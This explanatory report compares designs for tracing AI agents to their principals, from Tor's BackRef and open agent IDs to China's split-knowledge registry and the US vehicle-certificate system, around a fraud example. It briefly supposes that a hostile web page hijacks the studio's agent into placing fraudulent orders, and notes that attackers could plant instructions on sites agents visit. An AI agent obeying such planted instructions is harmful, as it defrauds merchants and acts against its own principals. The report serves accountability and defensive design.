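Tor also shows the problems that separation causes when nobody can trace an action back to its source. The administrators of a website attacked through Tor see the exit relay's address, so they may think the relay's operator was responsible. Similarly, a university web server that admits anyone with a campus address will admit strangers whose traffic leaves Tor through a relay on campus.

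In 2004, Dingledine and colleagues had not yet seen any exit abuse on their small network. They argued that Tor did not allow any new kind of abuse, since spammers could already use thousands of badly configured machines. Even so, they called preventing abuse through open exits "an unsolved problem" and expected an arms race.

Dingledine and colleagues' main remedy for abuse was the exit policy, in which each operator declares which outside connections a relay will make. Most relays at the time refused some kinds, such as outgoing email. The researchers also suggested filtering out known attacks, or labelling traffic so that victims would know it came from an anonymity service. These measures reduce abuse or protect the operator, but they don't identify the person responsible.

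Exit abuse affects Tor's other users too. If fewer people are willing to run exits, an adversary has fewer places to watch. *Introducing Accountability to Anonymity Networks* (Backes, Clark and colleagues, 2013) mentions several organisations that chose to run middle relays to avoid being drawn into investigations. Dingledine and colleagues write that a bad reputation also drives users away, which leaves a smaller crowd for the remaining users to hide in.

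Tor's ExoneraTor service records which relays were online and when. A relay operator accused of an attack can use it to show that their machine was a relay at the time. But Backes and colleagues point out that it can't prove a particular connection came through Tor, so it doesn't rule out that the operator made the connection themselves.

Companies that act for many agents could be in the same position. Suppose the studio's agent buys through a purchasing platform, which places thousands of customers' orders from its own account. The shop would see the platform's account on all thirty-one fraudulent orders. If the platform couldn't show which agent had sent them, it might demand every customer's legal name or turn small customers away. Honest users can therefore lose some privacy when actions can't be attributed.

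### How BackRef traces a connection backwards

Backes and colleagues designed BackRef to let each relay prove which machine passed it a connection. BackRef reuses the numbers from Tor's key exchange as a signing key pair. The secret x is the private key, and gˣ, which the relay receives, is the public key. The user's software creates a new pair for each relay, so the signatures do not reveal the user's identity.

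Call the public numbers for the entry, middle and exit relays X₁, X₂ and X₃. The system works as follows:

1. The user's software sends X₁ to the entry relay. The user's internet provider keeps evidence that X₁ came from that customer.
2. The software signs X₂ and the current time with the secret behind X₁. The entry relay checks and stores this signature, then signs X₂ with its own permanent key and sends it to the middle relay.
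3. The software signs X₃ and the time with the secret behind X₂. The middle relay checks and stores this signature, then signs X₃ with its own permanent key and sends it to the exit relay.
4. The software signs the destination's address and the time with the secret behind X₃. The exit relay checks and stores this signature before it opens the connection.

Suppose the website later reports an attack. The exit operator finds the signed request, which matches X₃, and produces the middle relay's signature on X₃. The signature clears the operator, who could not have forged it. The middle relay can use its records to show that the circuit came from the entry relay. The entry relay's records contain a network address, and the internet provider confirms that X₁ came from the customer at that address.

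A dishonest relay can't easily blame someone else. It can't accuse a relay that was not on the circuit without forging that relay's signature, and it can't attach one user's request to another user's circuit without a secret that only the innocent user's software has. Backes and colleagues checked the design with ProVerif, a program that analyses security protocols. In their model, a false accusation against a user is possible only if all three relays and the internet provider are corrupt. Each step adds 36 bytes of data. On a desktop computer of the time, a signature took less than a millisecond to make and nearly three milliseconds to check.

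BackRef has several limits, which its designers acknowledge. Ordinary Tor users have no registered keys, so tracing the "last mile" from the entry relay to the user depends on the internet provider. The trace also stops at any relay that has kept no records, although the operators of relays that do cooperate can still clear themselves. Exit operators can exempt websites from the system, and an operator who objected to logging could exempt the whole internet.

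The stored records are also dangerous, because anyone who obtains them from all three relays on a circuit can identify the user. Backes and colleagues suggest encrypting the records and sharing the decryption key among several trustees. If the operators change their encryption keys regularly, old records eventually become unreadable, whereas ordinary Tor provides that protection as soon as the circuit closes.

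The same kind of chain could help when one agent passes work to another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for using agents across organisations, calls for logs of messages between agents so that investigators can reconstruct what went wrong. With signatures like BackRef's, the purchasing platform could also prove which agent had given it an order. He et al. draw on BackRef's formal treatment of false accusations in their account of China's agent-identity system. A registry would also help with the last step of the trace, because a shop can require agents to have registered keys, while Tor doesn't require this of its users.

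### Hiding the route and proving an identity

A registered key is compatible with Tor. Someone who logs in to a site through Tor is, in the words of Dingledine and colleagues, "anonymous to the network yet authenticated to the responder". People also commonly browse websites without Tor and without logging in, which reveals their network address but proves nothing about who they are.

An onion service is a website that people reach through Tor without learning where its server is. Its address is a 56-character string that encodes the site's public key (*Onions in the ATmosphere*, 2026), so visitors can check that the site they have reached holds the matching private key. This shows that it is the same site as last time, but not who owns it. An agent's pseudonym gives a shop the same limited assurance until a registry vouches for the principal behind it.

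Hiding the route and proving an identity are therefore independent decisions. The studio's agent could connect to the shop through Tor and still show a credential. This would also help the exit operator, because the shop could investigate a signed order from agent 4417 instead of having only a relay's address.

### A minimal design for the studio's agent

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an identity system for agents should let others check whom they are dealing with, attribute actions afterwards and intervene when an agent malfunctions. The credentials should have a defined scope and an expiry date, and the agent should not be able to transfer them. A simple system for the studio could meet most of these aims in five steps.

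To register, the studio shows the registry its company papers, and its agent's software creates a pair of keys and sends the registry the public one. The registry stores the studio's name in record 208 and gives the agent the pseudonym 4417. In a separate file, it keeps the join key, a note that record 208 belongs with agent 4417. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes signing each event in a registry and linking it to the one before, so that tampering is evident. This would stop anyone from secretly giving agent 4417 a different owner after a fraud. If the studio runs several copies of the agent, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* would have each copy use its own identifier.

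The registry then issues a credential. It states that the holder of this public key is agent 4417, which acts for a verified principal and may spend up to $500 per order until 31 March. It doesn't contain the studio's name. The design can't stop the studio from giving its private key to someone else.

When the agent places an order, it signs a random number from the shop together with the goods, the price and the shop's name. The random number prevents anyone from resubmitting an old order. The shop checks the signatures itself, so the registry doesn't learn about the purchase.

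The studio and the shop also have to decide how much the agent should sign. The options described by He and colleagues range from one proof per session to a signature on every message. More signatures make more actions traceable, but they also create a more detailed history under the agent's identifier. Here it makes sense to sign each order but not ordinary browsing, because orders can cost the shop money.

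The shop keeps the credential, the order and the agent's signature in its log. The shop and the registry need to keep their records for matching periods. If the shop has three years to bring a claim but the registry deletes its join keys after one, much of the shop's evidence will no longer be traceable to a developer.

After the fraud is discovered, the shop takes its thirty-one signed orders to a court. If the court finds the evidence strong enough, it orders the registry to name the principal behind agent 4417. The registry needs only the pseudonym and the relevant dates to answer, so the court doesn't have to show it the orders. The court can then decide whether to give the shop the name. The registry's answer shows who registered the agent, but not why the agent placed the orders.

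| Step | What the registry learns | What the shop learns | What the model provider learns | What the court learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The studio's legal identity, and the agent's public key and pseudonym | Nothing | Nothing new, since it already has the studio's account | Nothing |
| Credential | The agent's spending limit and expiry date | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Signed order | Nothing, if the shop checks the credential itself | The order, the delivery address, the pseudonym and, unless the agent uses Tor, the network address | The prompts and replies behind the order | Nothing |
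| Retained log | Nothing | The agent's purchase history at that shop | The account's history of prompts, if the provider keeps it | Nothing |
| Authorised opening | That a court is investigating agent 4417 | The studio's name, if the court discloses it | Nothing, unless the court asks for its logs | The orders and the studio's identity |

A single pseudonym also lets shops link the studio's purchases. Kühlewind and colleagues recommend using a different identifier in each context. The registry could issue fifty credentials at once for use at fifty shops, each with its own pseudonym and public key. It would then have fifty join keys to protect, but would not know which pseudonym the agent had used at which shop.

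The registry's size also limits the studio's anonymity set. Kühlewind and colleagues observe that Oblivious HTTP relays protect privacy better when they have more users, which favours a few large operators. A larger registry would likewise hide the studio in a bigger crowd, but it would be a more valuable target for thieves.

The greatest weakness of this design is that the registry can reveal who is behind an agent by itself. If an employee of the shop asks a friend at the registry who is behind agent 4417, the friend can complete the trace by answering, without any court order. The credential, the signed orders and the shop's log would work the same way if another institution held the join key, if several institutions each held part of it, or if nobody held it. Proposals for agent identity differ mainly in who holds the join key, and some would have the agent show its principal's name from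 the start.

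## The view that every agent should carry an open identity

An open identity removes the need for a join key. The studio's agent shows the shop a credential that carries the studio's legal name, and the shop stores the name with each order. The shop already knows which studio the agent belongs to, so no registry employee can leak that information to it. The shop can still name its customer if the registry closes or loses its files.

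Few researchers want every agent to publish its principal's name, and most who design agent identities accept some confidentiality. But any design that keeps the records separate loses some advantages of a visible name.

### What a visible name gives the shop

Knowing the studio's name helps the shop before anything has gone wrong, whereas a court-ordered opening comes only after the loss. The shop can look the studio up, ask other suppliers about it, or require a deposit if it has never heard of the company. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare this with ride-hailing services, which verify drivers' identities to reassure passengers.

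A ban works only if a new identity costs more than the next fraud will earn. If each fraudulent order is worth $400 and a new pseudonym costs $10, someone who is banned after every order still makes $390 each time. Creating many false identities to get around a system's rules is called a Sybil attack. Chan and colleagues mention a person who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and setting up fake accounts to stream it. If the shop bans the studio's legal name, the two developers have to form another company or borrow someone's name before they can order again.

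Some losses are also too small for a court. If a bad order costs the shop $200, an application to reveal the buyer's name could cost more than the shop would recover. With the name on file, the shop can write to the studio instead. Having the name matters even more if the two developers did not intend the fraud. They may not know that a hostile web page has taken over their agent. If the shop phones them after the third strange order, they can switch the agent off before it places the other twenty-eight.

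South, Marro and colleagues (2025) add a legal argument in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be liable for an act it never authorised if a reasonable outsider would have thought the agent had permission. How courts will apply the doctrine to AI agents is uncertain. A signed statement of what the studio allowed its agent to do would let the shop check the agent's authority instead of judging by appearances.

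### IDs for individual agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session or one running copy with its own history. The model's name is not enough, because two people can give the same model different instructions, and an attacker may hijack one copy but not another.

The ID contains an identifier and a set of attributes. The researchers suggest including the system's documentation, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. The ID can also name the operator. They think it may be suitable to share the user's identity only with government authorities.

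The agent presents its ID to the services, people and other agents it deals with, and regulators or auditors may obtain it later. Whoever writes the ID, usually the operator, signs it. The ID also has to be cryptographically bound to what the agent sends, so that nobody can attach a copy to a different agent. Anyone who receives the ID still has to trust whoever wrote it.

In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, a user's agent starts several sub-agents at different companies and has each of them make scam calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the call record. Police can follow the links between IDs back to the original agent, then ask its operator who the user is. Chan and colleagues concede that police might also be able to trace the user through network addresses, so the IDs might only save time. The user could also choose operators that don't issue IDs, unless the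 telephone company requires IDs.

An ID can carry certificates about an agent's safety, but these are only as reliable as the certifier. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, later TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checks. One study found that the websites it certified were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

### Tying an agent to its user

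South and colleagues would name the user. They build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people log in to one website with an account from another, such as Google. Their system uses three tokens, which are small files of signed data:

1. The user logs in to an identity provider, which signs a token about the user.
2. The user registers the agent with the provider. A second token describes the agent and may list its abilities and limits.
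3. The user signs a delegation token, which states what the agent may do and until when. It contains references to the other two tokens, so nobody can attach the permission to a different user or agent.

The shop checks that the three tokens fit together before it accepts an order. Describing the agent openly can also prevent mistakes. South and colleagues imagine a medical portal that gives a physician's agent full access to a patient's records but isn't told that the agent can't process video, so the agent misses a specialist's video assessment. If the token had listed this limit, the portal could have sent the recording to a person for review.

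The user's name may not be enough for a legal claim. South and colleagues allow the identity to be just an email account. If an employee sends a company's agent, the token also has to show that the employee acts for the company.

Agents can pass tasks on to other agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes cryptographic methods that prevent an agent from passing on more authority than it has. If the studio's agent is allowed to spend $500, a helper it appoints can't spend more than that.

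### Signing web requests

Web Bot Auth is an IETF project that lets automated software identify itself to websites. According to the charter in IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, it covers AI agents that act for people as well as search-engine crawlers, but not the authentication of the people themselves. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft:

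1. The company that provides the agent publishes its public keys at a web address it controls.
2. The agent attaches this address to each request, with a signature and an expiry time.
3. The website fetches the keys from the address and checks the signature. It can store the keys for later requests.
4. If the signature is valid, the website can record, limit or block that address.

The company can change its keys without losing its reputation because the address stays the same. But the signature identifies only the address, and in Meunier and Major's words it "says nothing about who operates the Agent". For a shopping assistant with thousands of users, the address would lead to the company that provides the assistant. If the studio signed its own agent's requests, the address could lead to the studio.

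Bans may not last either, since a company can abandon a blocked address and set up another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want websites to recognise their software. A shop could restrict unfamiliar addresses to make a good record worth keeping, but this would also restrict honest newcomers.

A minimal signature is also poor evidence of what an agent ordered. It covers the shop's domain name but not the goods or the price, so anyone who observes it can reuse it for a different request to the same shop until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. The agent can add a signed fingerprint of the order, but the draft doesn't require this, since most automated traffic only fetches pages.

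### Identifiers without a central registrar

An agent's software can create a decentralised identifier, or DID, from a public key without asking a registry. A shared record, usually a blockchain, lists the public key so that services can check the agent's signatures. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, argue that central registration suits agents badly, because people can copy and retire agents at machine speed on platforms that don't trust one another.

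A decentralised identifier (DID) alone doesn't identify anyone, and Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can register valid DIDs and copy models at almost no cost. Their design therefore adds a fingerprint of the model, measurements of the agent's behaviour, and a delegation that ties the agent's actions to a human principal for a limited time.

The behaviour measurements address a weakness of reputation. Someone could build up a good record with a well-behaved model, then replace it with a malicious one under the same identifier. The studio might have trouble supplying the model's fingerprint, because its agent uses a model on another company's servers. The delegation is the only part that identifies a person the shop can contact.

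| Proposal | Party named | Who receives the identity | Who signs what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent IDs | The individual agent and, if included, its operator | Services, users and other agents, and sometimes regulators | The ID's author, usually the operator, signs the ID |
| Delegation tokens | The user and the agent | The service, while the identity provider can observe the logins | The identity provider signs the user's identity, and the user signs the permission |
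| Web Bot Auth | A web address that belongs to the agent's provider, which may be its developer or operator | Every website that receives a signed request | The provider's key signs at least the website's name and the provider's address |
| DIDs with delegation | The agent's key and a human principal | Services that check the agent's credentials | The agent signs to prove control of its key, and issuers sign claims about it |

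### Standards and practice in late 2026

Web Bot Auth is behind schedule. The IETF approved the working group's charter in October 2025, with a target of April 2026 for submitting the authentication standard for approval. The group published the first official version of its draft on 1 September 2026. Some companies already use the method. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites, verifies the signatures, according to *web-bot-auth*, a personal blog post. Cloudflare recommends that signatures expire after about a minute, but doesn't check the one-time numbers that can prevent their reuse.

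Payment companies are developing their own protocols. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes one from Google, in which the user's authorisation is a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction. This would give the merchant better evidence of an order than a minimal Web Bot Auth signature. Visa has a protocol for authenticating agents to merchants, and OpenAI and Stripe have one that standardises checkout.

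In June 2026 China's State Administration for Market Regulation announced seven national standards for connecting AI agents. A Xinhua report, *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布* (卢, 2026), lists their subjects as overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, and how agents are described, find one another, interact and use tools. The report also mentions unified authentication and full traceability. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) says the identity framework is for all AI agents.

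But an agent can be traceable without a public name, and the Xinhua report doesn't specify whose identity a code would reveal or to whom. These standards are also separate from the system run by China's State Information Center, which splits identity information between institutions.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February it published a concept paper on agents inside organisations, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). One of its questions is whether the information identifying an agent should be permanent or last only for a task. An agent whose identity changes with every task can't build up a reputation unless something links the tasks.

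Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* says that the paper drew more than 600 responses and that NIST's demonstration project is still planned. NIST has released a summary of the comments and now reviews feedback on a rolling basis. Agent identity is also a research area in NIST's wider AI Agent Standards Initiative.

If the shop has a name, it knows whom to approach, but it still needs a way to get its money back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying agents' harmful behaviour as less mature.

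### The privacy costs that proponents concede

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues acknowledge that less anonymity could expose people to doxxing (publishing someone's private details to harass them). It could also discourage whistleblowers and people with unusual ideas. Attackers who know which websites an agent often visits could plant hostile instructions there.

An ID can cause harm even without a name on it. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues warn that companies could use IDs to record an agent's activity across websites, as they do with cookies, and that the times and details of its actions could reveal who the user is. Services might also rank users and unfairly refuse some of them. If someone steals an ID, its innocent owner may be blamed, so the researchers advise investigators not to rely on IDs alone.

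South and colleagues concede that an identity provider such as Google could follow a user's agents from one service to another, because it handles every login. Nottingham (2026), in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, reports fears that all bots might eventually have to authenticate, which would make new bots harder to introduce and favour large companies. Websites could also block software that people choose to use, such as accessibility tools.

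An open identity would let shops match the studio's purchases by name. It would also take away the anonymity the studio used Tor to get when it checked a supplier's prices.

### Three replies, applied to the studio

One reply is to reveal the name only to some parties. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues stress that linking an identity to an agent doesn't require making that identity public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when needed, much as internet providers give customers' details to criminal investigators. South and colleagues suggest using a different pseudonym for each service, or credentials that disclose only the necessary facts.

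These measures would protect the studio, but they would remove much of the benefit claimed for openness. The shop couldn't look the studio up before selling to it, and the studio couldn't carry its reputation from shop to shop. The intermediary would also have the same power as the registry that held the join key. Chan and colleagues don't settle who should be able to request a name from it, or under what conditions. Chocron and colleagues designed their tracing method to work without registering every agent in advance or continuously exposing identities, but the method depends on the model provider's records.

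Meunier and Major recommend that a signing key represent a role, a company or an automated service rather than an individual, because a key tied to one person could be used to track that person. This works well for a company with 10,000 employees but does little for a two-person studio, whose name may be enough to identify its owners.

The last reply is that identity should be required only when an action could do serious harm. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments, mainly for large payments and for agents that contact people, and would still let agents without IDs use services. Nottingham's analysis supports a selective approach, because a website can limit excessive traffic based on behaviour alone, whereas lists of permitted and banned bots imply some real-world identity.

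Under this approach, the studio could browse anonymously and give its name only for large orders. But if the shop set the threshold at $500 per order, the agent could place thirty-one orders of $490 each, worth $15,190 in total, without giving a name. *Provable Authority* addresses a similar problem in spending permissions by limiting both each transaction and the running total. The shop could also apply a threshold to the running total, but only if it could tell that all thirty-one orders came from the same customer, which requires at least a pseudonym.

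## The view that two institutions should each hold half of the link

A pseudonym lets the shop add up the studio's orders without learning the studio's name. But if one registry holds both the name and the join key, one dishonest employee there can complete a trace. He et al. describe a system that divides the registry's knowledge between two institutions, so neither can name the principal alone. They call this split-knowledge binding, after a practice in key management where several people each hold part of a secret key.

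In the Chinese system, the two institutions are government agencies. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, knows who a person is. The State Information Center, a public institution under China's economic planning agency, knows which agents that person has registered. Neither shares its half of the link with the websites and companies that deal with the agents.

### How the Chinese system binds an agent to a person

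Suppose one of the studio's two developers registers the agent in their own name. They open the Center's app, which redirects them to the ministry's app for an identity check that includes a face scan. The ministry then tells the Center that the person is real and supplies a reference number, say R-731, but no name. The Center always gets the same number for this developer, but any other service that uses the ministry's check gets a different one, so two services can't match their customers by comparing numbers.

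China's Ministry of Public Security built its national online identity authentication service for people, not AI agents. The service's rules, *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (公安部, 2025), took effect in July 2025. They provide for a "network number", a string of letters and digits that corresponds to a person's identity without stating it.

To link the agent, the developer next installs a connector, a piece of software from the Center, on the machine where the agent runs. The agent creates a key pair and keeps the private key. The Center registers the public key and issues a credential that ties it to a decentralised identifier belonging to the developer. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which runs the .cn domain, gives the agent a public address that looks like an email address. The developer must link each new agent separately, but the ministry doesn't repeat the face scan.

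Each time the agent calls a service that requires accountability, it uses the credential to generate a fresh proof that a verified principal stands behind it. The proof leaves out the reference number and the developer's identifier. The service checks the proof and keeps it as a record of the call. The agent can also sign the content of its messages. Without that signature, the record shows that agent 4417 called the shop, but the shop may need other evidence of what the agent ordered.

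A trace requires two legal demands. An authority first orders the Center to provide the reference number for agent 4417, and the Center supplies R-731. The authority then orders the ministry to identify who R-731 refers to.

| Party | What it holds before a trace | What it learns from a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | R-731 is this developer | An authority wants to know who R-731 is |
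| State Information Center | R-731 registered agent 4417 and its public key | An authority is interested in agent 4417 |
| CNNIC | Agent 4417's public address and public key | Nothing |
| Shop | Agent 4417's orders and proofs | Nothing, unless the authority tells it |
| Legal authority | Nothing | The developer behind agent 4417 |

If the studio registered as a company, the China Organization Data Service, which manages business registration data, would do the ministry's part. He and colleagues focus on individuals because company identities are already mostly public.

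In Tor's terms, this is a circuit without a middle relay. The ministry and the Center each know who holds the other half, and both store the number that joins the halves. The system's privacy therefore depends on the two agencies refusing to cooperate outside legal process. He and colleagues acknowledge that this is an assumption about government and that the software does not guarantee it.

### No sign yet of a launch or of operating figures

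In July 2026, He and colleagues wrote that the system was working in internal testing and would open to the public in the third quarter. As of early December, there appears to be no public confirmation that it opened, and no operating figures.

Several other Chinese schemes for identifying agents have started, and their figures are easy to mistake for this one's. 央视新闻's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026), a state television report, says officials had issued more than 2,000 agent identity codes by late July. Those codes belong to the seven national standards announced in June, which SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) describes as guidance documents.

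In September, a state research academy began trial operation of an agent registration centre in Xiamen, following one in Beijing, according to 厦门日报's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026). CNNIC, a partner in the split system, has also launched a separate platform with Alibaba Cloud. That platform relies on domain names, certificates from two authorities and a tamper-evident log of registrations, according to IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026). None of these reports mentions a split between the ministry and the Center.

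He and colleagues promise to publish figures after the launch, including how many agents people have registered and how often authorities have used the trace. Some may appear only as ranges, or not at all, because they are government data. The researchers also commit in advance not to treat zero traces as a success, since it might only mean that few people use the system.

Nearly everything known about the system comes from people with a stake in it. Yifan He, the first author, is the founder and chief executive of Red Date Technology, which helped develop the platform and owns shares in the joint venture that operates it. The other authors work at the State Information Center, CNNIC and the China Organization Data Service. Yifan He told Ozelli, in the interview *Chinese blockchain and crypto trends to watch with Yifan He*, that identity infrastructure is one of the two areas where Red Date's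 business is increasingly concentrated.

The paper discloses these interests and discusses the design's weaknesses with unusual openness. But the system is closed, so outsiders can't check whether the two databases are as separate as the paper describes.

### An earlier split, for cars

American engineers had already divided a similar link among several institutions. Connected cars can broadcast their position and speed to one another many times a second to avoid collisions. A car must be able to verify that a warning comes from a genuine device, but if every message carried a fixed identifier, anyone with enough roadside receivers could follow the driver.

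The US Security Credential Management System (SCMS) gives each car a stock of short-lived certificates. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes a design with at least 20 certificates per car per week, or 1,040 a year. The car switches among them so that its messages don't all carry the same identifier.

| Authority | What it knows | What it doesn't know |
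|---|---|---|
| Registration authority | Which enrolled device asked for certificates | What the finished certificates contain |
| Certificate authority | What each certificate contains | Which device will receive it |
| First linkage authority | One secret seed for each device | The second seed, and which device it belongs to |
| Second linkage authority | The other secret seed | The first seed, and which device it belongs to |
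| Misbehaviour authority | Which certificates other cars have complained about | Which device they belong to |

The registration authority shuffles requests from many cars before passing them on, so the certificate authority can't tell which requests came from the same car. The certificate authority encrypts each certificate for the car, so the registration authority can't read it when passing it back.

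This creates a problem when a car starts sending false warnings. Blocking one certificate leaves it with 19 others for that week alone, and nobody has a list of which certificates belong together. The two linkage authorities solve this with a pair of secret seeds. Each authority runs its seed for a car through a hash function every week to produce the next week's seed:

s(week + 1) = H(s(week))

Each authority uses the weekly seed to calculate a different number for each of the car's certificates. The certificate authority combines the two authorities' numbers with XOR and puts the result in the certificate as its linkage value. If the first authority's number is 1010 and the second's is 0111, the linkage value is 1101. The first authority can't recognise the certificate from its own number, because the second number could have turned 1010 into any four-bit value.

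When other cars report false warnings, the authorities revoke the car as follows:

1. The misbehaviour authority asks the certificate authority which request produced the reported certificate. It gets back a fingerprint of the request.
2. The registration authority matches the fingerprint to an enrolled device and stops giving that device new certificates. It doesn't tell the misbehaviour authority which device it is, but it does supply the labels under which the linkage authorities filed the seeds.
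3. Each linkage authority hands over its seed for the current week.
4. The misbehaviour authority publishes both seeds. Other cars use them to calculate the bad car's linkage values for this week and every later one, and ignore any message whose certificate contains one of them.

Publishing two short seeds therefore cancels all the car's remaining certificates without naming the owner. The hash function can't be reversed, so the seeds don't reveal where the car was in earlier weeks, but they do make it easy to follow from then on if it keeps broadcasting.

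The vehicle system was designed to exclude bad devices, while the Chinese system also has to identify a person. If the shop only wanted to stop agent 4417 from ordering again, two linkage authorities could arrange that without a file of names, but to get its money back, the shop needs someone to hold the name. Both systems rely on separate organisations keeping to their roles, but the vehicle system needs more of them to cooperate before anyone can group one device's records.

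### Identity trusts outside the state

SpruceID proposes that regulated intermediaries, which it calls identity trusts, issue credentials for the agents of people and companies. A trust could be a bank, a fiduciary or an independent organisation. It would know which person or company each agent acts for, and would disclose the name only through legal process. This is meant to keep any government agency from seeing every transaction.

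Suppose the studio's bank acts as its trust. The bank has already checked the two developers' identities, and the shop can verify the agent's credential without contacting the bank. The agent could hold a separate credential from another issuer to show what it may spend. No central body would have a list of every agent in the country.

But an identity trust, as SpruceID describes it, holds the whole link between the agent and its principal, so one employee of the bank could leak it, and one court order would be enough to obtain it. The proposal limits the damage by spreading customers over many trusts, so that a leak at one exposes only its own customers. The Chinese design instead divides every customer's record in two. The approaches could be combined, with one trust holding names and another holding agents, though the studio would then have to pay and trust two institutions.

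SpruceID offers the trusts as one possible arrangement. It leaves open who should be allowed to run a trust and when an agent should have to identify itself.

### The case for dividing the link

The ministry's file links names to reference numbers, and the Center's file links reference numbers to agents, so a thief would need both files to connect a name to an agent. Nor could a curious employee at one institution make that connection, or an official who puts improper pressure on only one of them.

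The benefit of dividing the link depends on how long a stolen half remains useful. Suppose each institution has a 2% chance each year of having its file stolen, and the thefts are independent. Over ten years, the chance that the full link is stolen is about 18% for a single registry (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and about 3% for a divided one. If the reference numbers changed every year and both institutions deleted the old ones, both thefts would have to happen in the same year, and the ten-year risk would fall to about 0.4%. But the Chinese reference numbers are permanent, so a file stolen in 2027 will still match one stolen in 2033. Deleting old numbers would also make the previous year's frauds untraceable. The assumption of independence may be too optimistic, because the same contractor or foreign intelligence service might get into both institutions.

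He and his colleagues put even more weight on what businesses can't see. The shop never receives the name, so it can't sell it, leak it or hand it over to a rival's lawyers. A supplier can't recognise the studio from its credential and raise the price. For people who worry mainly about what companies do with their data, this is a large improvement on an open identity.

He and colleagues also argue that some way to trace agents is unavoidable. Financial services already have to identify their customers almost everywhere, and a system in which nobody could ever trace an agent would, in their view, let people escape accountability. The practical question is then how to limit the power to trace. They compare their design with the objections in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), a well-known report by Abelson and colleagues against giving governments special access to encrypted data. They think splitting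 the link answers the worry about creating one very attractive target for attackers. They say it only partly answers the worry about added complexity, and doesn't answer the worry that building such access makes it normal.

### One state can compel both halves

The ministry and the Center report to different parts of government, but both belong to the Chinese state. He and colleagues say that the state can lawfully compel both, and they call this the design's main limitation. They argue that two demands still take more work than one and leave two sets of records. An official who wants to identify thousands of people improperly has to involve more staff and create more evidence.

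That defence is weaker when the police are investigating. The paper lists law enforcement among the authorities that may trace an agent, and the ministry that holds the names also runs the police. Once the Center has handed over R-731, the investigators may only need to ask colleagues in their own ministry. The Center could then be the only outside body able to object.

Law and policy oblige both agencies to answer only valid legal demands, but no technical safeguard stops either from answering an improper one. He and his colleagues reply that most systems of lawful access depend on rules in the same way. They accept that requiring a cryptographic quorum for each trace would prevent abuse better, but say it would mean rebuilding the ministry's national service, which the agent project has no authority to do.

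A court or government can also order an institution to change how its system works. In a case that Dingledine and colleagues cite, a German court in 2003 ordered the Java Anon Proxy project to add a function that recorded who visited one particular site. The service sent users' traffic through a fixed chain of servers, and the court could compel the people who ran them, so the police didn't have to break into each server. Users found the new function in the published source code, and a higher court later suspended the order.

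The Chinese system has an obvious place for a similar change. The ministry's service can reply anonymously or, to government agencies with legal authorisation, with a plain name. The Center currently receives anonymous replies. If an order switched these to plain names, the Center would hold both halves of the link for everyone who registered afterwards, and the developers might not notice, since nobody outside can read the code. He and colleagues point out that anonymous replies are standard for the national service and part of its privacy policy. This suggests that the split wasn't chosen for the state's convenience, but the policy could still change.

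### Separate records are hard to audit

The separation that protects the studio also makes abuse harder to detect. The Center can log when and under what authority it released agent 4417's reference number, and the ministry can log that it resolved R-731. An auditor checking whether a complete trace was proper would want to see both entries together, but would then know who is behind agent 4417. He and colleagues therefore withdraw any claim that the system can be audited end to end. They suggest a future oversight body that could demand both logs, under its own legal limits.

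For a less intrusive check, each agency could in principle give the auditor only the case numbers under which it made disclosures, without the agents or the references. If the ministry had resolved 55 of the Center's references in a month and courts had approved only 40 cases, the auditor would know that something was wrong. This would catch careless bulk tracing, but not an official who used a genuine order in one case to look up an agent from another, or two agencies that both left a disclosure out of their logs.

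The person identified could also complain, but the system doesn't notify them. He and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that most countries do the same in legal proceedings. They add that neither agency knows a person has been identified, because each handles only a reference number, so any notice would have to come from the legal authority.

That is hard to accept in the ministry's case, because it has to look up a name to answer the request. The reference number is also unique to the Center, so the ministry can tell that the inquiry concerns someone's agents. The ministry could notify the person after a delay if the law required it to. Without notice, the developer may first hear of a trace when a case reaches court, and a trace that leads to no case may never be disclosed.

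### Tracing may spread to smaller matters

A tracing power introduced for serious fraud can later extend to unpaid fines, civil disputes or routine monitoring. The researchers regard this as a well-documented pattern that no protocol can stop. If the law lets more officials make valid demands, both agencies will answer them, as the system is designed to do. The researchers say that an independent oversight body with real powers, regular reviews with expiry dates for the tracing rules, and published statistics on how often authorities use them are still needed.

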